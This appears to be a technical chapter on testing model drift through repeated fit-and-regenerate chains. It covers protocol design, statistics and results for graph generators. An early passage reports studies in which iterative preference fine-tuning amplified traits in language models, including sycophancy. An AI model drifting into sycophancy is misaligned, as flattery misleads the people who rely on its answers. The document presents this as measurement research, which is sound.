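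Training from scratch in every round takes too much compute for larger models. Guo and colleagues instead return each time to the same pretrained model, which has seven billion parameters, and fine-tune it for three passes over the new text. They chose this design to separate the effect of degraded data from the effect of drifting parameters.

If training continues from the previous round's model, traces of the source data in the weights can slow the drift, while side effects of repeated training can add to it. The model also accumulates more training with each round. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, controlled for this by training a second line of models for the same number of steps on fresh real text. After five rounds, the smaller of their two models had 2.13 times the perplexity of its counterpart on real text (perplexity measures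 how poorly a model predicts text). Because both had the same amount of training, the gap comes from the switch to generated data.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) compared restarting each round from the initial model with continuing from the previous round's model. They gave a model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and then trained it repeatedly with direct preference optimisation, which makes chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. The chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. When training continued from round to round, the trait grew stronger in many runs, sometimes to an extreme. It mostly did not grow when each round restarted. The exception was training with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where the trait grew at first but stopped growing after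 the second round.

In the continuing runs, every round pushed the weights further from the initial model, so the growth reflects the training objective as much as the model's preferences. An evaluator who wants to find a model's bias should therefore restart from the initial model each round. Continuing makes sense for testing a training procedure that also keeps training the same weights from round to round.

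### Sample size and sampler settings

Every round should use the same number of samples, but no single number is right. A small sample makes the drift faster and noisier. When Guo and colleagues cut the sample from 50,000 passages to 5,000, their measure of structure peaked in round one or two instead of round three. More worryingly, sample size can determine whether a trait grows at all. When Roe and colleagues fine-tuned models on generated documents, a trait grew with 30 documents per round but held steady or faded with 50. In another of their experiments, adding two examples to the 24 that had instilled the trait turned growth into decay. A drift seen at only one sample size is therefore weak evidence, and a second run with perhaps ten times as many samples is well worth doing.

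Graph models often leave less choice, because the sample is a single graph. The Kronecker model in its usual form can only produce graphs whose number of nodes is a power of two. The airline network has 2,905 nodes, so the first copy must have a different number, such as 2,048 or 4,096.

The evaluator needs to keep the sampler settings fixed and record them. Xie and Hu note that low temperatures and tight cut-offs remove rare cases from the generated data, which then serves as the next training set. Guo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p cut-off of 0.95, which keeps the most likely next words until their probabilities add up to 95 percent and discards the rest. A word with a 1 percent chance at some point in the text may then never appear there, however large the sample. Their chains therefore test the model and the sampler together. The natural setting for testing a language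 model alone is a temperature of 1 with no cut-off.

The choice of prompts is easy to overlook, but it might affect where the chain ends. Roe and colleagues reused one set of user questions in every round, which is a sensible way to keep rounds comparable but also makes those questions a constant outside influence on the chain.

Only the random seed should change between rounds. Vats and colleagues kept theirs fixed, which matters little with 50,000 images but can matter a great deal with small samples. In the bell curve example with 100 samples per round, chance typically changes the variance by 14 percent. Reusing the same random numbers repeats that change in every round, which makes noise look exactly like a bias. After ten rounds, the variance is either 3.7 times the original or 22 percent of it.

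### Number of chains

A single chain is weak evidence because its result may not recur with a different seed. Roe and colleagues reran cases in which fine-tuning had strengthened a trait, ten times each, with new seeds but the same first model. The trait grew again in none of the ten reruns for superstitious optimism and in five of the ten for sycophancy.

Sikdar and colleagues ran 50 chains for each combination of model and graph, while Guo and colleagues ran five per condition. If chains are equally likely to drift up or down, all five will drift the same way one time in sixteen, so even complete agreement is not conclusive. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that with five chains, their nominal 95 percent confidence intervals contain the true value only about 81 to 83 percent of the time.

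The number of chains can partly make up for their length. Averaging over K chains divides the random error by √K. If each round adds a constant bias b and a random error of typical size s, the accumulated bias after T rounds is therefore twice the random error when

K × T = 4 × (s/b)².

One chain takes 400 rounds to show a bias one-tenth the size of the random error, but 40 chains can show it in ten rounds each. The chains can run at the same time, while the rounds within a chain must run in sequence. By this formula, 50 chains of ten rounds can reveal a bias of about 9 percent of the random error, and five chains of ten rounds can reveal one of about 28 percent. The formula assumes equal steps, so a chain that slows down is less sensitive than the formula predicts.

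The chains must be independent, which is difficult with GraphRNN, a neural network that learns from a batch of graphs and generates a batch. Sikdar and colleagues gave it 50 identical copies of the source, had it generate 50 different graphs, and used all 50 for the next fit. The 50 graphs in each round come from one fitted model and have the same ancestors. They are effectively one chain with a large sample, so the spread among them does not show how much a second chain would differ.

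### Length and stopping

| Study | Each fit starts from | Data per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguinaga and Weninger | Scratch | One graph | 10 |
| Sikdar and colleagues | Scratch | One graph (GraphRNN: 50) | 10, some 50 |
| Guo and colleagues | Same pretrained model | 50,000 passages | 10 |
| Briesch and colleagues | Scratch | 10,000 expressions | 50 |
| Vats and colleagues, handwritten digits | Scratch | 50,000 images | 100 |
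| Vats and colleagues, photographs | Scratch | 50,000 images | 10 |
| Gupte and colleagues | Previous round's model | Fixed amount of text | 5 |

Stopping at ten rounds seems to be mostly a custom. *Learning Hyperedge Replacement Grammars for Graph Generation* (2018) also stops at ten and compares the last graph with the source. This choice has some support for graphs, since Sikdar and colleagues extended chains to 50 rounds and found that most results had settled or completely degenerated after the tenth. Other models take longer. Under replacement, Briesch and colleagues' chain did not shrink to a single repeated expression until round 39, and one of Vats and colleagues' digit chains was still drifting after 100 rounds.

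A stopping rule prevents an evaluator from ending a chain when the result happens to look good. Vats and colleagues treat a chain as stationary when its local drift and its cumulative drift both change by less than a set tolerance from one round to the next. Their criterion is a reasonable basis for a stopping rule, but it has two weaknesses.

A slow chain can pass the test immediately. The slow two-state chain from the previous section closes 0.4 percent of its remaining gap per round. If all chains start in state A, 25 percentage points from the final split, the first round moves the split by only 0.1 points. With a tolerance of one point, the chain would count as finished with nearly all of its drift still to come. A turning point can also be mistaken for the end of the drift. In the chains of Guo and colleagues, the measure of structure that peaked in round three later fell well below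 its starting value.

It helps to require several rounds in a row with little change in any statistic before stopping, and to estimate how much change remains. If the changes shrink by a constant factor q per round, the remaining change is the last change times q/(1 − q). Guo and colleagues fitted such a curve with q of about 0.84, so by their estimate about a sixth of the total change was still to come when they stopped at round ten. They predicted that 95 percent of it would be complete by round 17, but elsewhere in the paper they put convergence at 25 to 30 rounds. Such extrapolations are rough, and an observed plateau is much better evidence of convergence than a fitted curve.

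### Runs that fail

Some models cannot complete the loop. Sikdar and colleagues left NetGAN, a neural graph generator, out of their results because it failed to finish even one round. They also dropped a network of Enron emails because many models could not handle it. Aguinaga and Weninger have no results for the Kronecker model on the roundworm network, and they attribute this to the network's degree distribution.

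A failure on the source data shows that the model and the source are incompatible, but not whether the model drifts. A failure in a later round means the model has failed on its own output, and leaving out such chains can bias the results. Suppose a model makes graphs denser and 10 of 50 chains run out of memory by round eight. The average over the other 40 excludes the chains that drifted most.

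The log should record the round and cause of each failure, along with the last valid dataset. Each average should come with the number of chains it includes. If a chain ends in an empty graph or endless repetition, the drift has reached its extreme, and the result belongs in the analysis.

### Running costs

Fifty chains of ten rounds require 500 fits for each combination of model and source. Extrapolating from the first round's running time can badly overestimate or underestimate the total.

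Sikdar and colleagues found that the running time of each round depends on the size of the current graph. Most of their models keep the number of edges roughly constant, so every round takes about as long as the first. The Kronecker model adds edges in each round, and its running time grows exponentially. If each graph had 1.5 times as many edges as the last and time rose in proportion, ten rounds together would take about 113 times as long as the first round alone.

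By contrast, BUGGE, which describes a graph by a set of rules for building it, takes much longer on the first round than on later ones, because the irregular details of a real network give it a huge number of possible rules to search. The graphs it generates are far more regular, so later fits are quick. Timing three or four rounds gives a better estimate of the chain's total running time than timing only the first, and a change in running time is a sign that the data are changing.

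The measurements also take time. Sikdar and colleagues could compute degrees and clustering quickly, but counting small subgraphs or comparing all shortest paths sometimes took hours on dense graphs. An evaluator who saves every dataset can compute the fast statistics first and use them to choose which rounds to measure with the slow ones.

For neural networks, training takes most of the computing time. The digit chains of Vats and colleagues took 200,000 training steps per round, or 20 million steps for 100 rounds. Accumulation would take even longer. With a fixed number of passes over the data, ten rounds take 55 times as long as the first round under accumulation, compared with 10 times under replacement.

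### A protocol

This version uses replacement and restarts the model each time. All chains advance together, so that one stopping decision applies to all of them.

```
fix in advance:
    source data D0, sample size n, sampler settings S
    starting weights W (random, or one fixed pretrained model)
    number of chains K, maximum rounds T
    statistics, tolerance e, number of quiet rounds w

for each chain k: D[k] = D0

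for t = 1 to T:
    for each chain k still running:
        start the model from W   (if random: draw new weights)
        fit the model to D[k]
        draw n new samples with settings S and a new seed
        if fitting or drawing fails:
            log k, t, the cause and D[k]; end chain k
        else:
            save the samples, parameters, seed and running time
            compute the fast statistics
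            D[k] = the new samples, unfiltered
    if no chain is still running: stop
    if the average of every statistic has changed by
       less than e in each of the last w rounds: stop

compute the slow statistics on selected rounds
```

A report on the test should state:

- where the source data came from, their size, and any cleaning;
- what went into each training set, including any real data, and any filter;
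- the starting weights, the length of training, and the rule for choosing the final weights in each round;
- the number of samples per round, all sampler settings, the prompts, and how the seeds changed;
- how many chains started, how many finished, and whether they were independent from the first fit onwards;
- the planned and actual number of rounds, and the stopping rule, with a note if it changed during the run;
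- every failure, with its round and cause;
- the running time per round.

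## Choosing statistics and measuring drift

An evaluator needs two distances to find out how far a chain has moved and when. Cumulative drift is the distance between the source data and the current round's data. Local drift is the distance between the current round's data and the previous round's. Sikdar and colleagues plot both for their graph chains and call local drift the "iterative" error.

The definitions work for any data once we have a statistic and a way to compare its values. We can use measures such as the Fréchet distance and latent dimension for images, and linguistic measures for text. Graphs have dozens of candidate statistics, and the choice often determines whether a chain appears to drift.

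### A worked example with three bins

Many graph statistics are distributions, such as the share of nodes with each degree. A common way to compare two distributions, P and Q, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. We average them into M = (P + Q)/2 and measure how far each one is from M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m).

Here p, q and m are the shares of P, Q and M that fall in a given bin, and each sum runs over all bins. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no bin in common.

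Suppose we sort a graph's nodes into three bins, for low, medium and high degree. The source has 60, 30 and 10 percent of its nodes in these bins, and the first copy has 50, 30 and 20 percent, so their average, M, is 55, 30 and 15 percent. The medium bin contributes nothing because its share is the same in both. The sum for the source is 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.55) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.15) = 0.0168. The sum for the copy is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.55) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.15) = 0.0143. Adding half of each sum gives a divergence of 0.0155.

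| Round | Low / medium / high degree | Local drift | Sum of local drifts | Cumulative drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 60 / 30 / 10 | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 50 / 30 / 20 | 0.0155 | 0.0155 | 0.0155 |
| 2 | 40 / 30 / 30 | 0.0113 | 0.0268 | 0.0523 |
| 3 | 50 / 30 / 20 | 0.0113 | 0.0381 | 0.0155 |

After round two, the cumulative drift is almost twice the sum of the local drifts. After round three, it is less than half the sum, because the third error undid the second. The sum of the local drifts doesn't show this reversal.

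The cumulative drift can exceed the sum of the local drifts because, for small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change. One move of 20 percentage points therefore adds more divergence than two moves of 10 combined. Bagrow and Bollt (2018) point out in *An information-theoretic, all-scales approach to comparing networks* that the square root of the divergence is a metric, so cumulative drift measured this way can't exceed the sum of the local drifts. With square roots, the cumulative drift after round two is 0.229 and the local drifts add up to 0.231.

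When drift is small, the cumulative divergence grows roughly with the square of the drift. Ten equal steps in the same direction produce about 100 times the divergence of one step, while ten random steps produce about ten times as much on average. A cumulative curve that bends upwards is therefore a better sign of bias than one that rises in a straight line.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't show the direction of a change, so the evaluator also has to plot the raw statistic. Its maximum is 1, so a chain that no longer overlaps with the source can keep moving while its cumulative drift stays flat. It also ignores the distance between bins. If every node has degree 3 in the source and degree 4 in the copy, the divergence is 1, and it would still be 1 if the copy's nodes had degree 100. The earth mover's distance, which multiplies the share of nodes that has to move by how far it moves,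 would be 1 in the first case and 97 in the second.

To measure drift over 50 chains, it is better to average their histograms first and then compute one distance from the source. Random errors cancel in a quantity that can go up or down, but a distance is never negative, so averaging the 50 distances leaves the noise in. Ratios should be averaged as logarithms. Edge ratios of 2 and 0.5 average to 1.25, which looks like growth, but their logarithms average to zero.

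### Reading the two curves together

| Local drift | Cumulative drift | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low and flat | Low and flat | The model preserves this statistic, at least over this many rounds |
| Low and flat | Rises steadily | Small steps in the same direction, as with a bias |
| High throughout | High but level | Large changes in every round around a stable centre |
| High in round 1, then low | Jumps in round 1, then level | A restricted model family, as with the Erdős–Rényi graphs |
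| Moderate | Rises, then falls | Later errors undo earlier ones |

"Low" here means no larger than the difference between two independent draws from the same model. Every chain must be compared against this noise floor. The table applies to only one statistic at a time.

### Two graphs that look the same to some statistics

A hexagon is a ring of six nodes and six edges. Two separate triangles also have six nodes and six edges. If the hexagon is the source and the triangles are the copy, the common statistics differ widely in how much drift they show.

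| Statistic | Hexagon | Two triangles | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 6 | 6 | Ratio 1 |
| Degrees | All 2 | All 2 | Divergence 0 |
| PageRank | All 1/6 | All 1/6 | Divergence 0 |
| Average clustering | 0 | 1 | Difference 1 |
| Average path length (connected pairs) | 1.8 | 1 | Difference 0.8 |
| Network portrait | Distances up to 3 | Distances up to 1 | Divergence 0.31 |
| Laplacian eigenvalues | 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | Distance 2.45 |
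| Triangles | 0 | 2 | Difference 2 |

An evaluator who tracked only edges, degrees and PageRank would call the copy perfect, although the graph has fallen into two pieces.

### Edges, degrees and PageRank

The edge ratio is the number of edges in the current graph divided by the number in the source. It takes very little computation, and exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The ratio doesn't show where the edges are, and a change in the number of nodes can distort it. If a Kronecker model shrinks the airline network to 2,048 nodes and keeps the average degree, the edge ratio is 0.70. The node count should therefore be reported with the ratio.

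The degree distribution gives the share of nodes with each degree, so it can be used to compare graphs of different sizes. It shows whether hubs are lost, but not how they connect to the rest of the graph. Moumiavnd Fard and Bagherpour (2026) demonstrated this limitation in *Beyond Local Descriptors* by repeatedly picking two edges, u–v and x–y, and replacing them with u–x and v–y. Every node keeps its degree, so their degree-based distance stayed at exactly 0 while a distance based on eigenvalues rose to 0.018.

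A node's PageRank is the share of time a random walker spends there if it follows edges and occasionally jumps to a random node. PageRank correlates closely with degree but also depends on how important a node's neighbours are. Its values are fractions, so comparing their distributions requires bins. Sikdar and colleagues use 100 equal-width bins from 0 to the largest value in either graph.

If 100 equal bins span the range from zero to the largest PageRank value, their width depends on the most extreme node. The average PageRank in the airline network is 1/2,905, or about 0.0003. If the largest value were 0.01, each bin would be 0.0001 wide and an average node would fall in the fourth. If a hub with a value of 0.1 appeared in a later round, the bins would become ten times wider and nearly all ordinary nodes would fall in the first, hiding real differences between them. The bins would also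 differ between rounds, so the divergences would not be strictly comparable. Choosing the bins before the run, with a last bin for anything larger, avoids both problems. The average PageRank also halves when the number of nodes doubles, so it helps to multiply the values by the number of nodes first.

The measured divergence also depends on the number of bins. With B well-filled bins, two independent samples of N values each from the same distribution have an average divergence of about (B − 1)/(2.8N) by chance alone. For 2,000 values, this is 0.0016 with ten bins and 0.018 with 100. The second figure is larger than every local drift in the three-bin example.

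### Clustering against path length

Average clustering describes the immediate surroundings of each node. It is quick to compute and responds strongly when a model loses triangles. But O'Bray, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models*, note that it cannot distinguish a set of disconnected cliques from a single graph in which every node is joined to every other, because every coefficient is 1 in both. The average also hides variation between nodes. A value of 0.5 can mean that every node has 0.5, or that half have 0 and half have 1, so a histogram of the coefficients is more informative.

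Average path length, the mean number of edges on the shortest route between two nodes, describes the graph as a whole. In Clique-Ring, two nodes are on average 125 cliques apart and passing each clique takes two edges, so the average path length is 250. Adding one edge between opposite sides of the ring reduces this to about 188, but raises the edge count by only 0.03 percent and hardly affects the clustering.

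This sensitivity can be useful, but one chance edge can look like a large structural change. Disconnected graphs cause a different problem because no path joins nodes in separate pieces, so most programs average over connected pairs only. The hexagon's average path length is 1.8 and that of the two triangles is 1, so the nodes appear to have moved closer together. Reporting the share of nodes in the largest connected piece prevents this misreading.

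Sikdar and colleagues plot average clustering against average path length, with one point per round, so each chain forms a trail. A move towards high clustering and short paths suggests that the graph is filling up with edges, while a jump to low clustering and short paths suggests that it has become random.

Finding all shortest paths is slow for large graphs. Aguinaga and Weninger instead started from 50 random nodes and counted how many others lay within one step, two steps and so on. The resulting hop plot also shows the distribution of path lengths, which an average hides. This method is faster but adds sampling noise of its own, so it makes sense to use more starting nodes if the hop plot changes noticeably with a different 50.

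### Portrait divergence

Portrait divergence compares path lengths in more detail. Bagrow and Bollt start from a table called the network portrait. Its entry for distance ℓ and number k is the number of nodes with exactly k others at distance ℓ. The row for distance 1 is the degree distribution, the next row counts neighbours of neighbours, and so on up to the longest distance in the graph.

They turn this table into a probability distribution by imagining a random draw of two nodes from the same connected piece, where both draws may pick the same node. The probability that the two are ℓ steps apart, and that the first has k nodes at that distance, is

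P(k, ℓ) = k × B(ℓ, k) / Σ n²,

where B(ℓ, k) is the entry in the portrait and the sum adds up the squared sizes of the connected pieces. Portrait divergence is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distributions of two graphs.

Each node in the hexagon is at distance 0 from itself, 1 from two nodes, 2 from two nodes and 3 from one node, so the probabilities of these distances are 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6. In the two triangles, each node is connected only to its two neighbours, so distances 0 and 1 have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.31. The method therefore needs no special rule for disconnected graphs, and it measures both local and global structure in one number.

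That number is hard to interpret on its own. Bagrow and Bollt found that the divergence between two Erdős–Rényi graphs with identical parameters can be anywhere from 0 to about 0.5. The divergence between an Erdős–Rényi graph and one that grows by attaching new nodes to well-connected ones was above 0.6. A value of 0.3 in a chain might therefore reflect only random variation, depending on the model. Some different graphs also have identical portraits, such as the dodecahedral and Desargues graphs.

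Graph size also affects the divergence, because k is a count, not a share. If every node is joined to every other, each has nine neighbours in a graph of ten nodes and ten in a graph of eleven. The two portraits barely overlap, and the divergence is 0.90, although most people would call the graphs nearly the same.

According to *Graph Pseudometrics from a Topological Point of View* (2021), the running time grows with mN + N² for N nodes and m edges. That is about 2.4 billion steps for the largest network that Sikdar and colleagues used, which has 21,363 nodes and 91,286 edges. The exact figure depends on the path-finding method. *Network comparison and the within-ensemble graph distance* (2020) gives a running time higher by a factor of log N because its implementation uses Dijkstra's algorithm. With either method, the running time increases when a chain makes graphs denser.

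### Laplacian spectral distance

The Laplacian of a graph is the matrix D − A. D has the nodes' degrees on its diagonal, and A has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The Laplacian's eigenvalues reflect how well connected the graph is, and the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of connected pieces. The hexagon has one zero eigenvalue and the pair of triangles has two.

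The spectral distance, or λ-distance, sorts the eigenvalues of both graphs and takes the Euclidean distance between the two lists. *DELTACON* (2013) gives the formula

d = √[(λ₁ − λ′₁)² + … + (λₖ − λ′ₖ)²].

For the hexagon and the triangles, the differences are 0, 1, −2, 0, 0 and 1, so the distance is √6, or about 2.45. Sikdar and colleagues prefer the Laplacian to A alone because fewer different graphs share the same Laplacian eigenvalues. Another advantage, according to *Tracking network dynamics* (2018), is that the eigenvalues barely change if a modification to the graph hardly affects overall connectivity.

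The distance has no upper limit, and its size depends heavily on hubs. The largest Laplacian eigenvalue is at least one more than the largest degree, so if a hub gains 500 edges, that eigenvalue's term can outweigh all the others. The normalised Laplacian, which rescales each entry by the degrees of the nodes involved, keeps every eigenvalue between 0 and 2. O'Bray and colleagues describe how to compare graphs of any size using a histogram of these eigenvalues, which the plain Laplacian does not allow. In a Kronecker chain, the first copy already has a different number of nodes from the original, so the comparison needs either the normalised Laplacian or a fixed number of eigenvalues.

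*Metrics for Graph Comparison* (2019) explains that using only the first few eigenvalues (the smallest ones, for Laplacians) focuses the comparison on communities and leaves out local structure. The number of eigenvalues included therefore partly determines what kind of drift the distance can detect. Even comparing all the eigenvalues is not conclusive, because different graphs can share the full set. *Spectral classes of regular, random, and empirical graphs* (2014) acknowledges this limitation but still recommends the method.

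Computing all eigenvalues takes time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes. Moumiavnd Fard and Bagherpour measured only 0.23 seconds for 1,000 nodes, although they call the computation intractable. With cubic scaling, a network of 21,363 nodes would take about 37 minutes. That is tolerable for a few graphs, but 50 chains of ten rounds would take almost 13 days on the same machine. Computing only the smallest eigenvalues is more practical for a test of that size.

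### Graphlets

A graphlet is a small connected subgraph, such as a triangle, a path of four nodes or a star. Aguinaga and Weninger argue that a generated graph should have the right numbers of graphlets as well as the right global properties. In their chains, the degree distributions mostly held steady, but a graphlet-based distance rose for almost all models and networks.

Sikdar and colleagues count the nine connected patterns with two, three or four nodes. They scale the nine counts to a vector of length 1 and use principal component analysis to reduce it to two coordinates for plotting. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of the counts, so a move along an axis can be read as, for example, more cliques and fewer paths.

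Because of the scaling, the vector stays the same if every count doubles, so graphlets can't replace the edge ratio. Frequent patterns also dominate the vector. A single hub with 1,000 neighbours can be the centre of up to 166 million four-node stars, so the loss of every four-node clique would hardly change the vector. Taking logarithms of the counts before scaling, or plotting each count separately, makes rare patterns visible.

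Graphlet correlation distance compares two graphs by the positions that their nodes occupy within graphlets, such as the centre or the tip of a star. For each graph, the method counts how often each node occurs in each position, then calculates how strongly the counts for different positions correlate across nodes. The result is the distance between the two graphs' correlation matrices. It is 0 for identical structures and has no upper limit. Since it uses correlations instead of counts, it describes the roles that nodes play but reveals little about the number of graphlets.

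Aguinaga and Weninger consider it difficult for two dissimilar graphs to match on graphlets, but Shirzad, Hassani and Sutherland (2022), in *Evaluating Graph Generative Models with Contrastively Learned Features*, construct two different graphs with the same degrees, clustering and four-node position counts. They also show that adding one edge can drastically change the clustering and position counts. Larger patterns would separate more graphs, but counting them soon requires too much computation.

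### Measures that need matched nodes

DeltaCon is a popular measure for comparing two graphs. It calculates how strongly each node influences every other node in each graph, then compares the results node by node. It has sensible properties, such as giving more weight to the removal of an edge that holds the graph together than to the removal of a redundant one. *Representation Integrity in Temporal Graph Learning Methods* (2025) uses it to compare successive snapshots of one network, where each node represents the same person throughout.

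In most fit-and-regenerate loops, node 17 of the new graph does not correspond to node 17 of the old one. Suppose a perfect model returns Clique-Ring with its node labels randomly shuffled. The structure is identical, but only about six of the 3,500 edges connect the same labels as before, so a measure that relies on the labels would show an almost total loss.

One could first search for the best match between the nodes, but this takes a lot of computation, and a poor match would look like drift. Some models, such as graph autoencoders, rebuild the edges between the original nodes. For these, DeltaCon could show which parts of the graph change first, but it would still not allow a fair comparison with models that create new nodes.

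### Choosing the set

A test needs at least one statistic that the model does not preserve by construction. If the model preserves all of them by construction, their curves will stay flat whether or not it is biased, so flat curves are evidence only that the software works.

| Model | How it builds graphs | What it preserves on average | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | Same probability for every edge | Number of edges | Clustering |
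| Chung–Lu | More edges for nodes of higher degree | Degrees | Clustering, path lengths |
| Block two-level Erdős–Rényi | Dense random clusters, then links between them | Degrees, clustering | Portrait divergence, four-node graphlets |
| Stochastic block model | Groups with set edge densities | Densities within and between groups | Clustering, number of groups found in each round |

Nobody knows in advance which properties a neural network preserves, so it makes sense to choose a broader set of statistics that covers both local and global structure. Clustering and path length are a minimum that takes little compute, while graphlets and portrait divergence are more thorough. PageRank adds little if the set already contains degrees, because the two are usually correlated.

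The next check is whether a statistic depends on graph size. A simple test is to draw Erdős–Rényi graphs with 2,000 and 4,000 nodes and the same average degree. The degree distribution stays practically the same, but average clustering halves and paths get slightly longer. If the model changes the number of nodes, part of the drift in size-dependent statistics comes from size alone. The evaluator can estimate that part by comparing the source with a reference model of the new size.

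The evaluator should fix the set of statistics before the run, along with the bins, the treatment of disconnected graphs and the number of eigenvalues. With 20 independent statistics and a 5 percent false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Someone who chooses the statistics after seeing the curves will nearly always find apparent drift. The evaluator can still calculate further statistics later from saved datasets, and an unexpected pattern may well be the most interesting result, but it needs confirmation from new chains.

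### Models that produce many graphs

Like GraphRNN, most newer neural models work with sets of graphs, and averages over a set can hide a loss of variety. If half the source graphs have clustering of 0.2 and half have 0.6, a model that only produces graphs with clustering of 0.4 still matches the average.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole sets. It describes each graph by a vector, such as its degree histogram, and uses a function called a kernel to measure the similarity of two vectors. For two sets X and Y,

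MMD² = average similarity within X + average similarity within Y − 2 × average similarity between X and Y.

If the sets come from the same distribution, the three terms cancel on average. A common kernel is exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), where the bandwidth σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance.

The squared MMD depends strongly on the bandwidth σ. Suppose all graphs in X have clustering of 0.5 and all graphs in Y have 0.4. The squared MMD is 0.01 for σ = 1, 0.79 for σ = 0.1 and 2.0 for σ = 0.01. At σ = 0.01 it has reached its maximum, so it would not rise if the clustering in Y fell to 0.1.

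O'Bray and colleagues found that three widely used graph models had been evaluated with three different kernels, and that any of the models could rank first depending on the settings. When they increasingly damaged a set of graphs, the MMD often stayed nearly constant until the damage was extreme, and sometimes it fell. In a chain, such settings could produce a flat curve, or even an apparent recovery, while the graphs keep getting worse. To guard against this, one can damage the source graphs before the run and keep only the settings whose MMD rises with the damage.

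The number of graphs matters just as much, because the simplest estimate of MMD includes each graph's similarity to itself, which is 1. If different graphs from the same distribution have an average similarity of s, the expected squared MMD between two sets of n such graphs is 2(1 − s)/n instead of 0. For s = 0.5, this is 0.05 with 20 graphs, 0.025 with 40 and 0.0005 with 2,000. The bias also shrinks if the graphs become more alike, so a chain can appear to settle down just because it is losing variety.

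Leaving out the self-comparisons removes this bias but not the random variation. In *PolyGraph Discrepancy*, Krimmel, Hartout and colleagues (2025) drew samples of different sizes from large sets of generated graphs. At 20 to 40 graphs, the usual benchmark size, the bias dominated the simple estimate, and the corrected one varied too much for reliable comparisons. Sikdar and colleagues used batches of 50 in their GraphRNN chains, which is not much larger. A remedy that takes little extra computation is to draw perhaps 2,000 extra graphs in each round for measurement only and still pass 50 to the next fit.

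MMD is not much use when each round produces only one large graph. Romano, Grassia and Mangioni (2025), in *Beyond MMD*, note that it compares distributions, not individual graphs. With one graph on each side, the simple estimate reduces to the distance between two vectors, and the corrected estimate is undefined. They propose a neural network that learns to place graphs of the same kind close together, so that it can score a single graph. Applied to a chain, it might show in which round a social network stops resembling one. But it misclassified many real social networks, including 19 percent that it labelled as infrastructure, so some changes of class would be false alarms.

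Learned features also miss some differences between graphs. A standard graph neural network, which updates each node from its neighbours, gives the hexagon and the two triangles identical features unless its input already distinguishes them. Shirzad and colleagues conclude that neither learned features nor hand-made statistics are always better, and they get better results by combining the two.

### PolyGraph Discrepancy

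Krimmel and colleagues replace the kernel with a classifier that tries to tell real graphs from generated ones. The better it succeeds, the further apart the two sets must be. If D is the probability that the classifier gives to "real", then

½ × average of log₂ D over real graphs + ½ × average of log₂(1 − D) over generated graphs + 1

is, apart from sampling error, a lower bound on the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the sets. PolyGraph Discrepancy is the square root of this value, with negative values set to 0. A classifier that always answers 0.5 gets 0. One that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 gets √0.85, or 0.92.

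The procedure splits each set in half. On the first halves, it tests six descriptions of the graphs: degrees, clustering, Laplacian eigenvalues, four-node and five-node position counts, and features from an untrained neural network. It then picks the description that best separates the sets, trains the classifier on all of the first halves, and calculates the score on the second halves. The classifier is TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data that needs no tuning.

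The scale makes the results easy to interpret. Two sets of real graphs from the same source scored between 0 and 0.02 on four benchmarks. DiGress, a diffusion model for graphs, scored 0.47 on planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges. A chain needs a measure that tracks gradual change, and some evidence suggests that this one does. While DiGress trained on graphs with communities, the rank correlation between the score and the amount of training was 0.77 in the expected direction, compared with −0.25 to 0.68 for five versions of MMD.

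A low score does not prove a good match, because the score depends only on the best single description. On lobster graphs, which are trees with short side branches, DiGress scored only 0.04, but the score was 0.48 when Krimmel and colleagues gave the classifier all the descriptions together. They recommend the single-description version because it shows which property differs, but calculating both would be sensible for a chain.

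The method also needs many graphs. Krimmel and colleagues found that scores became mostly stable above about 256 graphs. Moumiavnd Fard and Bagherpour tested a similar classifier on two sets of 30 graphs from the same distribution. In one of ten trials, it ranked a graph from one set above a graph from the other 63 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. They treat this as a reason to reject the method, but 30 graphs is far fewer than Krimmel and colleagues recommend.

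MMD would add a check for lost variety, though neither of the two Infinity Mirror studies used it. PolyGraph Discrepancy would put cumulative and local drift on one scale for all descriptions, and the description it selects would suggest what is changing. Krimmel and colleagues tested it on damaged datasets and single generations, not on chains. Measuring both drifts over ten rounds requires 19 comparisons, because they are the same in round one, and each comparison took one to six minutes on the benchmarks.

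It is unclear how well this would work in practice. The cumulative score might reach 1 within two or three rounds, after which only the local score would be informative. The selected description could also switch between rounds and cause jumps in the curve, so the plot should show the scores for all six descriptions. For models that produce one graph at a time, several hundred parallel chains could supply the sets of graphs needed to measure local drift from round two onwards. They would not help measure cumulative drift, because the source would still be a single graph.

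## Results on graph generators

Most of the evidence from the Infinity Mirror test comes from two studies. In 2016, Aguinaga and Weninger ran chains of ten rounds on six real networks. In 2020, Sikdar and colleagues tested more models and ran 50 chains for most combinations. Some models drifted as we would expect from their construction. In other cases the drift may come from sampling noise or from the software, and for one family of models the published results seem to contradict each other.

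### Stable degrees, drifting subgraphs

In their 2016 paper, Aguinaga and Weninger compared three main models on six networks: the roundworm's nervous system, the power grid of the western United States, internet routers, Enron emails, and co-authorship in general relativity and in computer science. They also wanted to include exponential random graph models, for which the user lists the relevant substructures by hand, but these models cannot handle even moderately sized graphs.

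The Chung–Lu model takes the degree of every node from the source and joins two nodes with a probability proportional to the product of their degrees. The Block Two-level Erdős–Rényi (BTER) model first builds small, dense random groups and then uses the remaining degrees for links between groups. The third model, the Kronecker model, has its own section below.

Degree distributions changed little over the ten rounds for all three models, except on the power grid, where later graphs lost some of their low-degree nodes. The graphlet correlation distance rose in almost every case.

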